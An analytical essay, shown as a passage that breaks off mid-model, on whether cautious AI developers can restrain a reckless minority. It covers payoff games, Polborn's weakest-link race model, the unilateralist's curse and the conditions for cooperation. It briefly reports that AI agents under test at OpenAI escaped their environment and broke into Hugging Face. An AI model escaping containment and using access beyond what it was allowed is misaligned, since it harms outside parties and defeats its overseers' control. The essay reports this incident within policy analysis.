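# Can a cautious majority of AI developers restrain a reckless minority?

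## What the problem is and who the parties are

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work. They also wrote that their employers would not slow down on their own because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

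Slowing AI development is a collective action problem. Many developers say they would go slower if their rivals did, but a few may refuse, and those few could decide the outcome for everyone. The question is whether the developers willing to slow down can restrain the rest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A much smaller share of ordinary staff signed. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, counted 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

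The signatories also did not commit themselves to much. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked for the ability to slow down and did not call for a stop. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The statement is good evidence that many senior people want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that a majority would use it.

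Press accounts made the claim about acting alone stronger than the signatories had. The Decoder summarised it as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone, but the signatories wrote only of pressure. A company under pressure can still slow down, and OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. The pressure affects how long a developer can hold back while others carry on.

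### Racing, restraint and free riding

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is racing when it develops faster, or with fewer precautions, than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. A developer that would act the same way without rivals is not racing in this sense, and promises of restraint from others would not slow it.

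Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping AI development for the sake of safety. Pacing is a milder kind of restraint that slows gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* uses the word this way and notes that Amodei was not proposing a moratorium when he called for pacing in a September 2026 essay. A holdout is a developer or state that stays outside an agreement on restraint or breaks it, whatever its motive.

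Economists call safety of this kind a public good, because nobody can shut others out of it and one person's benefit leaves no less for the next. Suppose a developer spends six months testing a model instead of training a stronger one. If the testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe, it lowers it for everybody, including rivals who kept training. But the developer alone loses the customers and investors who leave during those six months. Each party therefore has a reason to free ride, leaving caution to others and enjoying the result. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said when he signed that competition by default rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk.

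### Two games and a weakest link

How hard it is to stop free riding depends on what each developer would gain from it. Two games from game theory illustrate the main cases. In both, developers A and B each choose between restraint and racing. The illustrative payoffs rank each developer's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's listed first.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
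|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A gets more by racing in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes AI companies as being in this position, where everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

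The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. It differs from the first table only in that mutual restraint is now the best outcome and racing ahead of a restrained rival is second best.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should hold back if B does and race if B races, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the numbers are amounts rather than just rankings, and A gives a probability *p* to B's restraint, holding back has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is higher by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, so A does better by racing however much it trusts B to hold back.

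Suppose nine developers are willing to hold back and one is not. If the holdout's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, it benefits from the others' caution and also gains a lead by racing. Assurances will not persuade it to hold back, so the nine have to change its payoffs with a sanction for racing. In the table, a penalty between 1 and 2 on a developer that races against a restrained rival reduces its payoff from 4 to less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The nine must also stay united while they do this, and many of them may be conditional cooperators, who hold back only as long as the others do.

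A holdout with stag-hunt payoffs wants no advantage over the others and fears being the only one to slow down. It needs proof that the others are holding back, so verification serves the purpose that a sanction serves in the other game. A two-player payoff table can't show how the outcome depends on the number of developers that must take part. If restraint works only when all ten do, a single one that stays out for any reason makes restraint the worst choice for the other nine. If seven are enough, the nine can hold back without it.

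In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful party. The 2023 TIME essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* illustrates this with a crowd on thin ice and riches on the far shore. One person who sprints can drop everyone into the water, and once somebody runs, extra care by the walkers doesn't help. A cautious majority in this position gains more from slowing the holdout than from slowing itself further, and it may become discouraged about its own precautions. The analogy fits AI only if the holdout is capable enough to endanger everyone, so it matters how far the holdout is from the frontier.

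No one has settled which of these situations AI developers are in, and the formal models of racing discussed in later sections give different answers under different assumptions. According to the TIME essay, the answer depends partly on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. The essay also questions whether there is any prize for a lone racer. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the advanced AI itself, in which case even the developer that rushed would lose.

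### Three kinds of holdout, and how far behind they are

What a majority can do about a holdout depends on who the holdout is. The easiest holdout to restrain is a company under the same government as the others. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The US government has authority over all six and could in principle turn such commitments into law.

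Whether a company is a holdout can change over time. According to thezvi, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, was the one conspicuous absence among the signatories in July. Holland & Knight reports that Musk backed Amodei's call for pacing on the day it appeared in September.

The best models from the leading American companies score close together. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50 on an index that combines nine evaluations. The order changed within weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with 65, passing a newer Google model.

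Even that lead depends on the effort setting and the benchmark. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi noted at the end of November that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort, and that the top models tied at 62 one setting lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on another benchmark. None of these companies has much of a lead to give up for the sake of caution, and any one that stayed outside an agreement could be in front soon after the others slowed down.

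A rival state, or a company under its protection, is harder to restrain because no common authority governs both sides. In American debate, the rival is nearly always China. Amodei wrote in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, unpaced Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

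Estimates of the present lead vary with the yardstick:

- **In months.** The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14, in data that include models up to December 2025. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a newer Epoch estimate of six to seven months between one Chinese and one American model. The article added that the gap could reach nine months as US export controls and defences against copying take hold.
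- **In points.** The same article gives 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the index where Fable 5.2 has 65.
- **In per cent.** Bloomberg Intelligence, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October, put the gap at just 3 per cent on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A few points near the top of a test can represent months of work, and switching tests can change the gap a great deal. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its evaluations in October and based most of the index on private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The private tests probably deserve more weight, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.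 A fair estimate of the lead in late 2026 is somewhat more than half a year, with a wide margin of error either way.

The hardest holdout to find is a small group that doesn't develop frontier models. It may use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters (weights) for anyone to run or modify. It may also train its own model as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) gets cheaper. Such a group has made no promises, and nobody can recall the weights once copies are in circulation. The publisher may be a large company protected by a rival state, so one kind of holdout can supply another.

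Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the nonprofit Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But a small group cannot use most of that capability. The files of Kimi K3, a leading open model at the time, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone with modest means is therefore well over four months behind, though the models they can run are also improving.

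### Why a developer holds out, and whom others call reckless

Holdouts that train at full speed look the same from outside but may have different reasons. One may accept that the danger is serious and take the risk anyway, because it keeps the gains and most of the harm would fall on others. "Reckless" fits that developer, and a sanction is the natural response. Another may judge the risk to be small. It sees little gain in mutual restraint, so neither payoff table describes the choice as it understands it. Better evidence of danger might change its mind, but an assurance that others will hold back would not. A third may want restraint as much as the other developers do but distrust them. Threatening it with penalties before it has seen proof of their good faith could confirm its suspicions.

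People also disagree about who the reckless minority is. Amodei mainly means projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Qian replies that Chinese models have continued to lag in evaluations, and that much of the American fear of losing a race rests on poor evidence about China's strengths. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers also worry about open-weight models, which spread advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

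Others worry about developers that have themselves called for caution. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. thezvi wrote afterwards that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems with its models' behaviour. OpenAI had just endorsed the call for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development.

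## The view that the most reckless developer sets the risk

If AI development is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful party determines how safe everyone is, a majority's caution does little good while even one capable party races. Anthropic relies on a version of this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets how much protection its models need as they grow more capable. The company writes that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

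Anthropic had earlier promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause its own development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It changed the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, and justified the change mainly by a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

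### Why every player copies the loosest one

Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, gives the most exact statement of the argument in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper opens with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Such a fire would have killed people on both sides of the war, whoever had built the bomb. Polborn argues that AI developers face a problem with the same structure, and he models it in four steps.

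Each of *n* players chooses a number *x*, which measures how loosely it restrains its own technology. For an AI developer, *x* is how much it lets its AI do independently. A higher *x* makes the technology more powerful and more dangerous.

The technology causes a catastrophe if it reaches an unknown threshold on this scale. *F*(*x*) is the probability that a player who chooses *x* has reached the threshold. One system that reaches it ruins everyone, so the probability of catastrophe is *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ), where *x*ₘₐₓ is the highest *x* that any player chooses.

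If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser technology gives a player a better chance of winning it. Player *i* wins with probability

*w*ᵢ = *x*ᵢᵅ / (*x*₁ᵅ + *x*₂ᵅ + … + *x*ₙᵅ)

The exponent α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest player. When α is close to zero, all players have nearly the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest player is almost certain to win.

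A catastrophe costs every player 1. A player that survives without winning gets 0, and a player that wins gets πᵢ, so πᵢ is the value it puts on winning as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

*U*ᵢ = [1 − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)] × *w*ᵢ × πᵢ − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)

A player stricter than the loosest one can loosen its restraints to match without changing *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ), which the loosest player's choice determines. Doing so raises its own chance of winning, so any player that values the prize at all does better by matching the loosest. Leaving aside random choices, all players therefore choose the same *x* in every equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone).

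Going beyond that shared level is a different decision, because it raises the danger as well as the chance of winning. The player that values winning most has the strongest reason to do it. A shared level is stable only if that player, whom Polborn calls the most reckless, is content to stay there, and the other players' valuations make no difference. Writing π for the highest valuation, he shows that a level *x* below the maximum can be stable only if

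[(*n* − 1) / *n*²] × [απ / (1 + π/*n*)] ≤ *x* *F*′(*x*) / [1 − *F*(*x*)]

where *F*′(*x*) is the rate at which the risk rises with *x*. The left side measures the pull of the prize. The right side is the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls when the loosest player loosens by 1 per cent.

### Three cautious players and one that isn't

Suppose there are four players, α is 2, and *F*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)/10 for *x* between 1 and 10, so the risk of catastrophe rises from zero at 1 to 90 per cent at 10. The right side of the condition then becomes *x*/(11 − *x*).

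If all four value winning at 0.02 of the loss from catastrophe, the left side is about 0.0075. At *x* = 1 the right side is 0.1, so the condition holds and zero risk is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 0.02, so its expected payoff is 0.005. A player that moved to *x* = 2 would raise its chance of winning to 57 per cent but create a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, which would lower its expected payoff to about −0.09.

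If one player values winning at 1, as much as it values avoiding a catastrophe, the left side rises to 0.3. Setting *x*/(11 − *x*) equal to 0.3 gives *x* = 33/13, or about 2.54, and a risk of 2/13, or about 15 per cent. This is the safest equilibrium. The fourth player's expected payoff there is 0.058. It would get 0.054 by moving up to 3, and slightly less than zero by dropping back to 2 while the others stayed where they were.

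The three cautious players' expected payoff falls from 0.005 to −0.15, although nothing about them has changed. If they too valued winning at 1, the safest equilibrium would still be 2.54, so in this example three cautious players and one eager one face the same danger as four eager ones.

If the cautious three refuse to copy the fourth player and stay at 1 whatever happens, the fourth player's best choice is about 2.37, and the risk is just under 14 per cent. That is less than two percentage points lower than if they had copied, and each of them has cut its chance of winning from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent. This is the view at its strongest, since it doesn't depend on the majority being weak or hypocritical.

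The example has worse equilibria too. Every shared level from 2.54 to 10 is stable, because a player that tightens its restraints alone becomes less likely to win without making anyone safer. Polborn shows that maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, so it is one even for four players who value winning at 0.02. As in the stag hunt, these players can remain at zero risk if they expect one another to, or be stuck at 90 per cent risk if they expect one another to be maximally reckless.

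The outcome also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If α rises from 2 to 30, a player that loosens from 1 to 1.1 accepts a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe but raises its chance of winning from 25 to about 85 per cent. Even a player that values winning at only 0.02 would accept that trade, so zero risk is no longer an equilibrium among the four cautious players. Polborn proves that for any positive valuations, a large enough α makes maximal recklessness the only equilibrium. An AI race would have a very high α if the first developer to automate research left everyone else behind, and a low one if several companies shared the market.

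### Two rivals or many

Polborn's most surprising result is that the risk is highest with two rivals, provided that the keenest player values winning no more than it fears a catastrophe. With more players, being slightly less cautious is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player however many others it kills. If the keenest player values winning at 1, as in the example, the safest equilibrium carries a risk of 17.5 per cent with two or three players, 15.4 per cent with four and 5.5 per cent with ten.

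A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk rises. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on whether developers mainly decide how far to loosen restrictions on a technology they all have or how to spend a budget. Real developers do both, so it would be unwise to rely on a larger number of competitors for safety.

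The later model also supports the view. In it, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

### A more hopeful weakest link

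Economists studied weakest-link problems long before anyone applied them to AI, and the early results were encouraging. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared ordinary public goods, where everyone's contributions add up, with weakest-link goods, where only the smallest contribution counts. For example, if neighbours each maintain a stretch of the same dyke, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. He showed that people come much closer to providing the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule.

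Nobody can free ride when the lowest stretch of a levee sets everyone's protection, because a neighbour who builds low floods their own house. Building higher than the next stretch adds no protection either. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained that when there are two parties, each matches the other up to the most it would ever be willing to contribute. He placed the equilibrium at the top of the range in which they match.

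In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported it. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since everybody's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty.

Polborn's race differs from the dyke because developers compete for a prize. A neighbour who builds low saves some labour but doesn't take anyone else's house, whereas a developer that loosens its restraints takes business or power from the developers that don't. Polborn accepts Hirshleifer's reasoning about shared safety but finds that competition for the prize undoes much of it. If that is right, a majority could make AI development more like the dyke by shrinking the prize or sharing it out.

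Even the hopeful version gives the least willing party a lot of influence. In Hirshleifer's two-party case, the dyke is only as high as the less willing neighbour would choose. The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free ride, but it doesn't increase how much safety a party wants.

### When only the winner's precautions matter

In an older model of AI races, the most reckless developer does not always set the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Because only the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster, a careless team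 that is far behind does no harm.

A team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − *e* from another team's success, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that fraction is more than 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams, and rises with μ, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

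Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everybody knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting corners is worthwhile. The leading team then sets its safety at its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.9 accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and one that leads by 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent chance. The leading American developers score close together on public benchmarks, which would be a dangerous position in this model.

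There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

The model narrows the view but doesn't refute it. In the model, the rival that affects the risk is the one closest to the leader, and a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. But the other teams are assumed to stop once one has succeeded. If a careless team could still finish its own AI a year later, the winner's precautions would no longer determine the risk, and Polborn's rule would describe the situation better.

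### Recklessness without a prize

A majority can also come to grief through an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, and each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful and each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

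1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, leaving a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 per cent. None of them needs to be selfish or unusually careless, because the most optimistic judgement in the group decides what happens. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

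The same arithmetic applies to agreements that any member can block. If a good treaty needs the consent of all five parties and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule meant to protect a cautious majority can thus let one mistaken party overrule that majority.

The 41 per cent figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that exactly one is wrong and more likely that all are. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that anyone took the step would fall back to 10 per cent.

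This problem is easier to solve than Polborn's, because the parties want the same thing. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which a well-meaning agent should be less willing to act alone when others could act too. The agents might share their evidence, or each might ask what it would believe if it learned that it was the most optimistic of the group. In one of their calculations, a lone agent could act on any estimate of the benefit above zero, but one of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

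Developers could also vote. If five developers with independent errors take the dangerous step only when at least three judge it safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. The vote works only if a developer that judges the step safe holds back when outvoted, and one that wants the prize has less reason to hold back than one that is merely mistaken.

Bostrom and his co-authors raise an objection to their own proposal. Much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down, and a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons, which is less true of science today.

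### How far the conclusion depends on the assumptions

Polborn's players choose once and simultaneously, so none can respond to another, whereas real developers watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, keep the assumption that only the more advanced firm's technology determines the risk, but they let two firms see each other and stop at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race cannot go beyond the point at which a firm would gain nothing by continuing even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows that its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop as well. The race may end earlier, but never before the point at which a firm without any rival would stop.

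The result depends heavily on trust. In one version of the model, both firms would rather stop together from the start, but every equilibrium still ends in disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh also assume both firms have the same payoffs, so their hopeful result does not cover a majority facing one developer that values winning far more than the rest do.

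*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the stable outcome when the danger is low, either racing or pacing is possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that knowledge usually increases the risk, but the teams in their model can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to respond to a rival's move. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers can respond to what they learn.

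Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that if one firm credibly commits to developing more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. The worked example shows a small effect of this kind, in which the fourth player chooses 2.37 instead of 2.54 when the other three stay put. The effect can be large or negligible depending on the model, and nobody has measured it for actual AI developers.

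Polborn's players cannot punish one another either. If sanctions cut the value that the fourth player puts on winning from 1 to below 2/7, zero risk becomes an equilibrium again, but someone would have to detect the racing and impose the sanctions. His players also have no defence against a rival's dangerous system, whereas developers that stay at the frontier hope to build such a defence.

Polborn also assumes that every system faces the same unknown threshold, so once one player has gone to 2.54, three more at the same level add no danger. If each system instead had its own independent 15.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, four such systems would bring the total risk to 49 per cent, and three players keeping their own systems safe would cut it to about 15 per cent. A shared threshold suits a danger that comes with a given level of capability, whoever reaches it, while independent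 risks suit accidents that come from one company's mistakes, such as a faulty test environment. AI probably poses both kinds of danger, and if so, the cautious majority's own precautions reduce the risk more than his model implies, even if one developer refuses to be cautious.

The last assumption is that cautious players would rather match a reckless rival than lose. Their incentive to do so can be very small. In the example, a cautious player that stays at 1 while the others are at 2.54 gives up only about 0.0034, or a third of one per cent of the loss from catastrophe. A modest legal penalty or a bad conscience could outweigh that. Polborn notes that if loosening restraints made players directly worse off, those who value winning much less than the others might stay stricter. But this would do little to reduce the danger, since with a shared threshold the risk stays near 14 per cent whether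 or not the cautious players match the reckless one.

The little experimental evidence on this point suggests that falling behind tempts people to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants, had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Participants in a simplified game risk much less than a company does, so the experiment is better evidence that the temptation exists than of how many developers would give in to it.

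Polborn's own historical example supports the same conclusion. When Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first heard that a bomb might set fire to the oceans or the air, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. In the model, that is a valuation of zero, and a player with that valuation has no reason to copy anyone. Compton later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued.

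## The view that a cautious majority can hold an agreement together

In Polborn's model, cautious players copy the least cautious player because they gain so little by staying strict. Others doubt that developers are forced to race in this way. If a developer does best by holding back whenever its rivals do, cautious developers can sustain an agreement once they reach one.

The first step in this argument comes from a 2026 essay on restraint by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He thinks people are too quick to describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, when it may be closer to a stag hunt. He argues that nobody should assume the most destructive incentives from the start, but he doesn't claim that developers would slow down without any enforcement.

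### How bad would it be if the other side won?

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each country believes that if it built superintelligence first, there would be a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order that it leads. It believes the chance of extinction would be 60 per cent if its rival finished first. If neither rushed, it believes the chance would be 10 per cent, and the world order would lie somewhere between the two countries' wishes.

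A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and brings a better outcome if humanity survives. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to that risk, and leading the world may not be worth the added danger.

Whether it is worth it depends on how much each country dislikes the other's victory. Suppose that country A counts extinction as 0, its own leadership as 1, its rival's leadership as 0.5 and the shared outcome as 0.75. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. A's expected payoffs are then:

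| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **A races** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. A should restrain if it thinks B is more than 46 per cent likely to do the same.

If A values its rival's leadership at less than a ninth of its own, racing becomes its better choice whatever the rival does, and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and his co-authors would describe this as enmity above eight ninths. Two people can therefore agree on the extinction risk and still disagree about whether A has to race, because one of them considers a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

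Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case. Two rushed projects may fail for different reasons, so a second one can add danger even when the first is under way. If the added danger outweighs the added benefit, a developer does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

Carlsmith warns that a government's belief that its rival is certain to race can be self-fulfilling, whereas a credible offer of restraint makes cooperation more likely. He considers a holdout that doesn't take the risk seriously a harder case than either game, because it may race whatever others do and may not even want everyone to slow down.

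Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several together. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by using the time to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer without a lead can drop out of the race and do safety research for everyone, but those still racing remain as dangerous as before. Collective restraint addresses that danger but requires some way to bind the other developers. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about binding companies within one country, because resolving such problems is an ordinary task of government. He thinks it is much harder between countries.

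### Five things that make an agreement easier to keep

If the incentives can be changed, developers and governments can try to improve them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. By cooperation they mean investing enough in safety on the understanding that others will do the same. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree to.

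The first factor is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs, and they determine how much trust a company needs. Write *a* for a company's payoff when both sides restrain, *b* when it restrains alone, *c* when it races alone and *d* when both race. In a stag hunt, restraint is the better choice when the company's confidence in its rival is above

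(*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]

The table applies this to the two countries above, changing one payoff by 0.1 each time.

| Factor | Change in A's payoffs | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46% |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 35% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone is less costly | 22% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less | 35% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | 22% |

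In this example, protecting a party that holds back alone helps more than reducing the gains of one that races alone. Other payoffs would change the ranking, but the comparison suggests that a majority should protect its exposed members as well as threaten holdouts.

Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers' demands make unsafe products costly. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

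Industries can also try to police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. If so, a cautious majority of AI companies would do better with a regulator to enforce their promises.

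Repetition also helps, because companies that deal with each other for years can reward cooperation and retaliate against a breach. They can also forgive an occasional lapse, so that one misunderstanding doesn't start a cycle of distrust. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a game played once. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead has less reason to fear what its rivals will do next year.

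### How unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, to find out when caution survives competition. In its basic model, teams race in pairs. The first team to finish *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which the two split if they tie. Each round also brings a little revenue.

A safe team advances one step per round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. But a team that never takes precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. A team that takes precautions half the time faces half that risk.

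The teams then learn from each other. A team that earns *f*₁ compares itself with one that earns *f*₂, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))]

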